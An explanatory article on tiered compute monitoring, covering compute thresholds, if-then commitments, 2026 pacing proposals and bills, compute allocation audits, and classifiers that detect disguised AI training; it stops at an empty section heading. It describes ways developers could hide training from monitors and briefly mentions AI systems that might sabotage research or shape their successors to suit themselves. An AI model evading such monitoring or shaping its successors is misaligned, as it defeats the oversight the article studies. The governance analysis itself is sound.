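# Tiered compute monitoring: raising and lowering oversight of AI computing power as evidence of dangerous capability changes

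## What tiered compute monitoring is

Tiered compute monitoring is a proposed way to oversee artificial intelligence. A government, or a body acting for it, would monitor the use of AI computing power, or compute, more closely when evidence shows that AI models have dangerous capabilities, and less closely when that evidence weakens. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as giving real help in making a biological weapon. Compute includes the computing power used to train models and to run finished ones. Monitoring it means collecting information on who uses large amounts, how much they use, and for what. Each tier is a fixed set of monitoring measures, and higher tiers reveal more. In a low tier, a cloud company might report only that a customer had rented an unusually large number of chips, while in a high tier, inspectors might check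 what those chips were doing. The rules define in advance the triggers for moving between tiers, which are findings about dangerous capabilities.

No full regime of this kind appears to be in force anywhere. There are proposals and bills, and some laws and orders contain one part of the design without the others.

### Compute and who holds it

The basic unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single arithmetic operation on a chip. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it used. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ a week. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in European law, would need about 53,000 of these chips for a week, and more in practice because chips seldom reach their rated speed. Another common unit is the chip-hour,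 one chip working for one hour. Anyone who knows the type of chip can convert between the two units.

FLOP per second measures how fast a cluster of chips could work. A rule written in FLOP covers training runs, while one written in FLOP per second covers owning a large cluster, whatever the owner does with it.

Most AI compute belongs to a few compute providers, which own AI chips in data centres and rent them out or run their own models on them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chip market, estimates in *Hyperscalers control most compute* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon,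 Google, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave.

A lab's computing power is easier to monitor when the lab rents it from another company. Microsoft can report how many of its chips OpenAI uses without OpenAI's help, but Google owns both DeepMind and the chips DeepMind uses, so it would be reporting on itself. Much of the world's AI compute also lies outside the best-known labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's share of the world total was 10 to 15% at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably had under half.

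Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) find in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is much easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Large-scale training is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips in a big data centre, with a power supply to match. Chips are physical objects, so a seller or a state can keep them from a buyer, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are files that are easy to copy. Chips can also be counted, and very few firms make them. When they wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips, and the most advanced production depended on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which depended on machines from a single supplier, ASML.

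Sastry and colleagues concede that compute monitoring can miss some dangerous uses of AI. Running one copy of a finished model takes far less compute than training it, so a thief who has a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run it on hardware that monitoring would not detect. Some specialised models with dangerous abilities may never need much compute. Sastry and colleagues would also leave small-scale computing out of governance altogether, partly to protect privacy, so monitoring on these terms covers only industrial users.

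### Where to look, and how hard

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute, measured in FLOP, above which certain rules apply to a model. A capability trigger depends on what the model can do, which has to be measured with tests called capability evaluations.

Legislators have mostly relied on thresholds for training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines frontier models by a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶ FLOP. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, notes that the total includes compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

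Training compute is a practical basis for thresholds. Developers plan runs on tens of thousands of chips in advance, so they can estimate the compute before training starts, and a compute provider can check it without seeing the model's code or data. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds but call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk", because it is linked to risk through a chain of loose correlations. Training compute correlates with a model's loss, which is its error on the task it trains on, loss correlates with capabilities, and capabilities correlate with risk. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some researchers want thresholds, some would avoid them, and others would accept them only in combination with closer measures of risk.

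Heim and Koessler argue that crude measures should trigger light, provisional requirements, while precise measures may trigger demanding, definite ones. A compute threshold then works as an initial filter that picks out the few models that deserve attention, and evaluations of those models determine what their developers must do. Tiered monitoring applies the same reasoning to surveillance. The regulator uses compute to decide where to look and evidence of capabilities to decide how closely. If it relied only on capability triggers, it would have to test every model in the world, and it could do nothing about a training run until there was a model to test. If it relied only on a compute threshold, it would have to treat a harmless large model exactly like a dangerous one. Heim and Koessler also want precautions based on compute alone to be reversible if they turn out to be unnecessary.

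EU law already links compute and capabilities in a basic way. Under *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, a model can also be classed as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. The Commission can make that classification on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

There is no agreement on where to set compute thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, of which only four name any thresholds. Three of those set a level of training compute above which a developer would need a licence or come under monitoring, and the levels range from 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of a thousand. Fixed thresholds also become outdated. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass the European threshold, which dates from 2023,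 and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that companies report themselves, and that none has set up an independent technical check.

A more awkward problem is that capability no longer comes only from training. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026), by Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes gains from spending more compute when the model answers, from better tools and software around the model, and from restricted assets such as classified data. In one example, a technique that spends extra compute on each answer brought Qwen3-4B, a small model, level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. A threshold on training compute misses such gains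 entirely, and an evaluation done before a model's release goes out of date as users find better ways to run it. I don't think this makes compute monitoring useless, because a provider can count the extra compute if the user is large enough. But according to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing regime attaches its duties to training compute and none to inference, the running of finished models.

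### If-then commitments

The idea that oversight should increase in response to evidence of capability comes from AI safety policy. Its clearest early statement is *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. The paper sets out the general rule that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development where necessary until they are. Holden Karnofsky had helped to work out the approach in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and by the time of the paper Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published similar policies. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

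Most of the paper is about one example, the worry that a model might stand in for a human expert on chemical or biological weapons and so enable many more people to make one. Karnofsky's tripwire, the capability that sets off the commitment, is the ability to give a malicious person enough interactive advice that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he describes this person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant expertise, and he defines a substantial chance as more than roughly 10%.

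Once a model has the tripwire capability, its developer may release it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice, and must store its weights securely enough that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep a copy. Karnofsky accepts that this probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

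Until the tripwire is reached, the developer has to do little beyond running the evaluations, which is much of the appeal. People who think the capability is about to arrive can support the commitment because they expect it to produce safeguards soon, and people who think it will never arrive can support it because they expect it to require only some tests.

The ideal test of whether a model has reached the tripwire would ask novices to make and release a real weapon with the model's help, and compare them with a control group working without it. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky lists substitutes. Volunteers can attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless agent. A human expert can play the part of a future model over a chat line, which shows where in the process advice helps most. Testers can also ask the model questions that are easier than the real task, which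 was the usual method in 2024. A model that does badly on easy questions is unlikely to be a competent weapons adviser, but one that does well may or may not be. The commitments therefore leave a buffer by requiring safeguards once tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

Karnofsky acknowledged weaknesses in this approach. He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and thought that regulation would have to follow. Patchy enforcement could put careful developers at a disadvantage to careless ones. He also doubted that tests would ever fully rule out a tripwire capability. That is a much bigger problem for an oversight regime that is supposed to relax when the danger recedes than for a developer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* now covers twelve companies' policies and lists capability thresholds among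 their shared features, though how well such policies have held up is a separate question.

Tiered monitoring keeps Karnofsky's "if" but changes the "then", giving an outside body a closer view of the chips and of everyone who rents them, including customers who have done nothing to warrant it. The other source of the idea is law on this kind of intrusion. The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has ranked the aims for which governments may require communications data to be stored, so that more intrusive storage needs a weightier aim. Applied to compute, this ranking would require a separate justification for each tier.

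### Partial precedents and two open questions

Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the closest the US government has come to monitoring compute. It required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and to report the existence, location and total power of very large clusters. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has a capability trigger but no compute monitoring. A classified benchmark of cyber skills determines which models count as "covered frontier models", and their developers may voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before release. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, comes closer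 to a complete design. Auditors inside the companies would check how each company divides its compute between kinds of work, and the government would adjust the required shares as measured capabilities changed. The group calls its proposals tentative.

Whether a regime like this can work depends largely on who certifies the triggers, meaning the person or body whose finding that a model has crossed the line takes legal or contractual effect. A developer that certifies its own models has a commercial reason not to find a crossing, and a security agency may have its own reasons to find one. The June order gives the decision to the Director of the National Security Agency. De Mooy (2026) objects in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* that developers cannot predict or challenge a designation without published criteria. The administration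 reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to release it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Reversing the measures must also be lawful and practical. In the summer of 2026, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models. The shutdown ended after nineteen days, but De Mooy notes that customers who depended on the models had no published criteria to consult and no defined path to reinstatement. Compute monitoring would add further complications. A legislature may write the duty to monitor into a statute that the agency cannot relax by itself, and records produced under a high tier will remain on file after that tier ends.

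## The designs proposed so far

Nearly all the designs that come close to tiered compute monitoring date from the second half of 2026, and their main aim is to slow AI development. At the end of July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. "Pacing" has since become the usual word for delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes it from a pause. Under pacing, development goes faster when people are comfortable with security and slower when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions. Tiered monitoring likewise requires oversight to be both tightened and loosened. Leicht also complained in November that no one knew how to put pacing into practice,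 and the designs support his complaint, especially on how to lift restrictions.

### Capping compute and monitoring it

A cap limits what a company may do with its compute, while monitoring only collects information about what the company does. The two are easy to confuse because enforcing a cap requires monitoring. Suppose a regulator lets a lab use 20% of its compute to make models more capable, then cuts the limit to 15% after an alarming evaluation. The lab loses a quarter of the compute it could use for that work, but the auditors need the same records as before. A regulator could also tighten only the monitoring, by asking for weekly logs instead of annual totals while leaving the lab free to train whatever it liked.

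In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that almost every pacing rule depends on monitoring compute, even a rule that never mentions it. He thinks the obvious way around any restriction is to do the forbidden work on chips that auditors cannot see. For example, to enforce a rule that a new model must wait some months before it helps with research, auditors have to check that the company isn't running the model for that purpose on any of its internal chips, isn't getting the same help from a rival's released model, and has no chips the auditors don't know about. Lifland says he has medium confidence in these arguments.

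If he is right, monitoring has to be nearly complete before the first restriction is credible, which is a problem for a regime that wants little oversight in its bottom tier. The argument is weaker if the lower tiers forbid nothing, since a lab then has no rule to evade. But a company that hid chips while the tier was low would still have them hidden when it rose. So even the lowest tier probably needs a reliable record of who owns which chips, though it doesn't need a record of what each chip is doing.

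### The AI Futures Project's options

In August, the AI Futures Project published four rules for the US government to consider and suggested starting with the simplest, a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to devote all their compute to running finished models for customers. The group regards the pause as a stopgap and might skip it if catastrophic capabilities seem far enough away.

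A more lasting rule would set minimum shares of compute for certain uses, and auditors inside each company would check them. A company might have to use 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Auditors would not try to separate safety research from research that makes models more capable, because the two are hard to tell apart. The company would have to publish all the code and results from its safety share, with limited exceptions, so if it used that share to improve its own models, its competitors would get the improvements too.

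This proposal comes closest to a tier that moves with evidence, because the government would adjust these shares as capabilities changed. The group suggests measuring capabilities on a single scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, ideally with some private tests that companies cannot prepare for. However, the proposal leaves the adjustments to the government, which is a weakness if the aim is a trigger that everyone knows in advance. Lifland calls this kind of arrangement "quasi-conditional" when officials change the restriction in response to general observations without committing beforehand to what they will do. A lab under such a rule could see its score rise without knowing how the government would respond.

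As an alternative to the minimum shares, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. This would slow progress and delay the point at which AI systems could sabotage research or shape the next model to suit themselves. Nobody would have to certify the model's abilities, because the rule depends only on its age. But a reader of the project's post objected that it would be difficult to say when training ends. That seems a serious problem, as developers keep adjusting models long after the main training run, and California's SB 53 already counts such later work towards its compute threshold. The same reader worried that capabilities would build up without any real-world test of whether the models behaved as intended.

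The most ambitious rule would limit risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's activities, and the government could require, for example, that a company keep the existential risk it creates below 1% a month. A company with a strong safety case could then move faster, and companies would have a reason to agree on safer methods even if those were ten times less efficient. The AI Futures Project considers this the ideal regime if officials could run it well, but concedes that subjective risk estimates make it vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. The example limit would also let a company's risk accumulate to about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99¹²) and about 45% over five years, if each month's risk were independent.

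By November, members of the group were arguing for a simpler rule that does not depend on evidence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies publish audited accounts of how they use compute, then move compute away from research that makes models more capable. In its illustration, the share of compute that improves capabilities falls from about two-thirds to 20%, and the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI, by a year. They say a year is probably not enough, and that governments should use it to set up something more durable.

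The choice between a fixed cap and a conditional one depends largely on how near the danger is. Lifland thinks companies should begin pacing as soon as possible, so he sees waiting for a trigger as a waste of time. Someone who is unsure whether a dangerous capability is close has more reason to prefer a conditional rule, which imposes little burden until the evidence arrives. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, favors a conditional rule. It would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Past a threshold, the policy would give companies incentives to move compute and staff from that research into spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer, but it would not add any monitoring.

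### California's bills

California has gone furthest towards putting such ideas into law. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state require independent testing at every stage of a model's development. He also recommended that it gain the power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation once he took office in January.

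California State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December with the support of Attorney General Rob Bonta. Under the bill, as described in Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), leading developers would publish monthly reports on how much compute goes to safety work and how much to advancing capabilities, which independent evaluators would verify. The bill would also cap the share of compute companies could devote to recursive self-improvement and make them wait before using new models internally to train others. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, would review and adjust both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, without naming them, and that the cost of the independent evaluation was still undecided.

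A second report from the same small local outlet, Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), describes the trigger differently. According to this report, the emergency services office could step in after a finding that AI is advancing fast enough that it could threaten security or developers' control of their systems. The office could then limit frontier research, restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, require developers to devote a share of their compute to reducing risk, and delay the internal use of new models.

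The two accounts imply different kinds of rule. If the limits apply from the start, the bill sets a standing cap that the office raises or lowers each quarter. If they apply only after a finding, the bill sets an if-then rule that depends heavily on who makes the finding and on what evidence. The second account attributes the finding to lawmakers, which would not fit well with an agency's quarterly review. Under either account, the restrictions would change with events, but the monitoring would stay constant, with reports due every month.

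Senator Jerry McNerney's companion bills are blunter. One would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement, and another would require continuous human oversight of AI development by outside evaluators. The package also covers safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). All these bills are early in the legislative process, so their details may well change.

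Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, has planned a similar federal ban. His Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and would add criminal penalties, *'Civilizational extinction risk'* reported in September (Stan, 2026). The ban would end once the government had put those safeguards in place, whatever tests showed about the models. If Congress never agreed on safeguards, the ban would continue indefinitely.

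### Waiting periods and perplexity limits

Two proposals from inside the leading labs attach a restriction to each new model or to each advance in training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, developers could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to help improve future frontier models for some time after its development, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

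Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the idea but thinks the wait is too short. Using his group's model of AI progress, he estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide distributions and rest on what Lifland calls a generous assumption, that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement in a model. Amodei's rule covers only significant improvements, so it might barely slow a company that released many modest upgrades. Anthropic has said that it will voluntarily try a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that doing so throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively.

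They also disagree about what should trigger restrictions. Amodei would let the government block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk, through a well-defined administrative process that guards against arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, but he expects its judgements to be contested under any process, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle them. He would rather cap research compute than block models at capability thresholds. Auditors can count chip-hours even when experts disagree about what a model can do, though someone still has to decide which chip-hours count as capabilities research.

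Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that developers commit to common limits on training results until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches "a certain concrete milestone". The limits would be based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better), and on other measurements. Unlike most of the other proposals, this one includes a condition for ending the restriction, but the milestone still needs to be defined.

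Pachocki himself notes that labs' scores are hard to compare, don't correspond to evaluations that anyone could act on, and miss advances made after the main training run. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that labs could game the measure. For example, a very capable model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. They would still accept a perplexity limit as part of a larger regime.

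### International drafts

International proposals tend to start with a limit on compute and then add the monitoring needed to verify it. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, published a draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would use FLOP thresholds to limit the size of training runs, and would verify the limits by tracking AI chips and checking how they are used. The agreement would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. The restrictions would last until AI development could go ahead without catastrophic risk. An earlier paper from the same institute, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis,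 2025), sets out the technical measures that governments would need to stop dangerous development together.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten's *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a conditional treaty that comes closer to responding to evidence. Development above a compute threshold would require rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine the models and the developer's information security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Compute serves as the initial filter, as Heim and Koessler recommended. An added difficulty is that institutes from rival countries would have to agree on which risks are unacceptable.

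### How each design comes down

The designs differ most in what would end or loosen a restriction.

| Design | What overseers watch | What moves the level | Who decides | How it comes down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: minimum shares (limits compute) | How a company divides its compute | Measured capabilities | Government | Government adjusts the shares, up or down |
| AI Futures Project: nine-month rule (limits use of models) | Which models do AI research | A model's age | The rule itself | Automatically, one model at a time |
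| Larsen and Dean: 15% cap (limits compute) | Audited accounts of compute use | Nothing; the cap is fixed | The rule itself | A more durable regime replaces it |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act (limits compute and requires reports) | Monthly compute reports | Quarterly review, possibly after a finding of dangerous acceleration | California's emergency services office | Quarterly adjustment |
| Amodei: waiting period (limits use of models) | New models and their use in research | A significantly more capable model | A qualified agency | Each wait expires; the agency may lengthen future waits |
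| Pachocki: perplexity limits (limit training) | Perplexity and other measurements | Progress in understanding and monitoring AI | Developers, by common commitment | Limits end at a milestone |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute: draft agreement (limits compute) | Chips and training runs | Judgement that development is safe | The coalition of states | Limits end when the risks do |

Only the minimum shares and the California bill would regularly adjust a compute limit in both directions, though the risk ceiling would have a similar effect on companies whose assessed risk rose or fell. Under Amodei's proposal, the agency could generally lengthen the waiting period but not shorten it, although the wait for any particular model would end automatically. An automatic end lets a company know the date in advance, and no official has to take responsibility for declaring a model safe. But the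 wait ends even if no one has learned anything reassuring about the model.

Lifting a restriction on the basis of evidence avoids that problem, but Karnofsky doubts that tests can ever rule a capability out. A high score on a capability index is also unlikely to fall later. If measured capabilities only ever rise, restrictions tied to the index will never loosen unless the index also takes account of better safeguards or the original measurement turns out to be wrong. Pachocki's milestone is better in this respect because it depends on how well people understand the models, which can improve while the models stay equally capable.

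Lifting a restriction can also create danger. Lifland warns of a "software overhang" under rules that delay training runs but don't restrict research. Researchers would keep finding better methods during the delay, and the accumulated improvements could cause a sudden jump in capability once the government approved a run. Others could steal the unused methods in the meantime. Limiting research compute reduces the problem because it slows research too. Where research has continued, lifting the limit in small steps, with a new evaluation after each one, would be safer than removing it all at once.

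None of these designs has a procedure for reducing the monitoring itself when the evidence weakens. Even California's quarterly review changes only the compute limits and waiting periods, and the monthly reports continue. This makes sense to supporters of pacing, who want companies to be able to prove at any time how they are using their compute. Extending the same duties to cloud customers who had never trained a frontier model would be much harder to justify, and the tiers would then have to differ in how much customers must disclose as well as in what they may do.

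## Ranking the monitoring measures by what they reveal

Ranking monitoring measures by what they reveal requires knowing what data each one takes out of a company, who sees it, and what the company must store to produce it. Storage is easy to overlook. Under one design for data centres, inspectors would receive only strings of digits that reveal nothing by themselves, but the operator would have to keep a copy of nearly everything its customers sent and received.

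*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms for technical readiness, from deployable now to speculative. Of the seven that monitor compute, four are deployable now, at least in a basic form: billing records, workload classification, power metering and tracking chips through trade data. Counting operations on the chip itself still needs research. The ratings come from one author's reading of the literature and measure whether a mechanism could work, not how much it reveals.

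### Registers, identity checks and usage totals

The least revealing measure is a register of large clusters. The owner tells the government where a cluster is and how fast it can run, but not what it is used for. Executive Order 14110 set the reporting threshold at 10²⁰ operations a second for clusters with fast networking. That is about 320,000 A100 chips or 100,000 of the faster H100s.

Governments can check a register from outside, because large data centres use a lot of electricity and show up in infrared images. Chips can also help to prove where they are. A server at a known location sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. A quick reply proves that the chip is nearby, because no signal travels faster than light. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate this check, one of ten they assess, as new, highly effective and not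 invasive. But a register does not show what the chips are used for. A power meter at the building cannot distinguish AI training from climate modelling, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published false-positive rate for detecting training that way.

Identity checks come next. A compute provider confirms who a customer is, who owns and runs the company, and what it wants the chips for, much as a bank does before opening an account. The provider can keep these records and show them to the government only when a rule requires it. Avellar and Grunewald call such checks established and moderately effective because they can expose a banned buyer behind an intermediary. But the checks happen before a sale, so they can't provide continuing surveillance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them one step less ready because providers don't coordinate, so a customer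 refused by one provider can try another.

Usage totals show how much a customer has used. Providers already record the type of chip, the number of chips and the hours for billing, and from those records they can estimate the operations performed:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Peak FLOP per second is the chip's rated speed, which depends on the numerical precision of the arithmetic, so a rule has to specify which precision counts. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the job reaches, and it is the only term a provider cannot get from an invoice. Nvidia chips report "GPU utilisation", but that figure is the share of time the chip was busy, and a chip can be busy all day while running far below its rated speed.

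A regulator can avoid the problem by setting utilisation to 1. The formula then gives the most compute a customer could have used, and the provider can clear everyone whose maximum is below the threshold without looking at their work. Providers could also add up chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, an idea that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* takes from earlier work on cloud providers. The regulator would receive a customer's name and total only if the customer crossed the threshold. To check the provider's figures, auditors could compare them with the capacity it had allocated. Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits as novel, moderately effective and relatively invasive.

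Usage totals are already available and easy to collect, but they don't distinguish between kinds of work. A customer training a model and one forecasting the weather can have the same total. A determined company can also evade every measure in this ranking to some degree, for instance by spreading work among providers that don't compare records.

### Compute allocation disclosures

Larsen and Dean want companies to publish compute allocation disclosures, which are audited accounts of their compute use. These disclosures also reveal the purpose of the work. Larsen and Dean's method is the most detailed so far.

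It begins with a database of every job the company runs. Each entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs also include the code and datasets, with links to any AI agents that started the job or that the job started. Entries for customer requests include the model, the amount of text it processed and whether the exchange is later used for training. They also include the transcript, unless the company has agreed to keep none of the customer's data.

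The company converts chip-hours into a common unit, such as the hours an H100 would have needed. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into categories. Anything that improves capabilities counts as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. Larsen and Dean admit the definition has many edge cases, but they think its exact wording matters little as long as a company cannot use the other categories to make large gains in capability.

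The public would see only the results of the audit, which Larsen and Dean suggest reporting every two weeks. In their example, capabilities research and customers take most of the compute, while 7% sits idle, 4% runs classifiers that check for misuse and 4% goes to other research. The report would also include an estimate of the error, a list of discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside capabilities research. The auditor would choose these projects at random, with probability proportional to the compute each one used.

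If a company has mislabelled a fraction f of the compute it declares as harmless, the chance that the sample of 30 projects includes at least one mislabelled project is 1 − (1 − f)³⁰. That is 96% when f is 10% but only 26% when f is 1%. If the company kept mislabelling 1% for a year, the samples from its 26 reports would almost certainly include a mislabelled project. Somebody would still have to recognise the mislabelling from a description that the company wrote.

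Larsen and Dean say that this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditors. This estimate comes from reasoning about possible attacks, not from a trial at any company. An error of that size is also large compared with the limits the auditing would help enforce. If it means 6 percentage points of a company's total compute, a lab reporting 15% could be using 21%, which is two-fifths more than a 15% cap allows. Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any given detail.

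Disclosure gives the public a few percentages and some project descriptions, but gives the auditor a log detailed enough to reconstruct the company's research programme. Lifland considers public disclosure ideal but not essential, because verification happens between the company and the auditor. A regime could therefore begin with confidential reports and publish them only at a higher tier.

### Workload classification

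Allocation disclosures depend on the company's own logs, whereas workload classification infers what a chip is doing from its physical behaviour. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites earlier work in which classifiers distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, but only where nobody was trying to disguise the training.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether a classifier can detect AI training that somebody is trying to hide. The classifier reads nine signals that Nvidia chips already report, including power draw, temperature, memory use and the traffic in and out of the chip. It takes a reading once a second, which doesn't noticeably slow the chip, and never accesses the model, code or data. Rahman and Tajdari trained it on 1,404 runs of training, inference and unrelated work such as video rendering,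 about 117 chip-hours in all, on nine types of chip.

The classifier correctly identified whether a chip was training in 98.2% of 30-second windows. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new disguises for training and retrained the classifier to detect them. They also tested it on each family of disguises after leaving that family out of its training data, and its accuracy averaged 95.2%. When the evader had studied the classifier's internal workings, detection of new disguises fell to between 43% and 87%. Disguised training across several chips, which matters most for large models, was the easiest to catch, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it.

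Monitors have a physical advantage in detecting disguised training. Training on a piece of text takes about three times the computation of processing it, because training also requires calculating how to change each of the model's weights. A developer can spread the extra energy use over time or train less, but cannot remove it.

These results call for caution, partly because the largest test used eight chips, whereas frontier runs use tens of thousands. A false-positive rate of 3.06% would also produce about 88 false flags per chip per day (2,880 windows × 0.0306) if a regulator acted on every window, so a practical system would have to combine many windows before raising an alarm. The results also rest on the assumption that nobody has tampered with the readings, which is reasonable when a cloud company watches a tenant, because the tenant doesn't control the machine. Monitoring a company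 that owns its chips would require tamper-resistant hardware that does not yet exist in a form fit for regulation. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft agreement would need a tool of this kind.

An external sensor avoids some of the tampering problem. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a coil around a chip's power supply to measure the current, and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. Kimpson trained the detector only on idling and inference, the permitted work, so that it would flag anything unlike these. It flagged at least 99.9% of prohibited training windows, including training hidden in five different ways. When the operator alternated training with inference, the detector caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

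It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate a cluster of 10,000 chips with a sensor on each would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. It is more worrying that the detector can learn to treat training as normal, and raise no alarm afterwards, if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording the baseline of "permitted" work.

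Even a perfect classifier could show only that a chip is training a model, not which model, how capable it is or whether it is dangerous. The distinction between training and inference is also becoming less clear. Reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of the work of improving models, has the model produce large numbers of answers and then learn from them. Larsen and Dean count producing those answers as internal inference, and a classifier that uses only physical signals would probably do the same.

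### Audits and inspections

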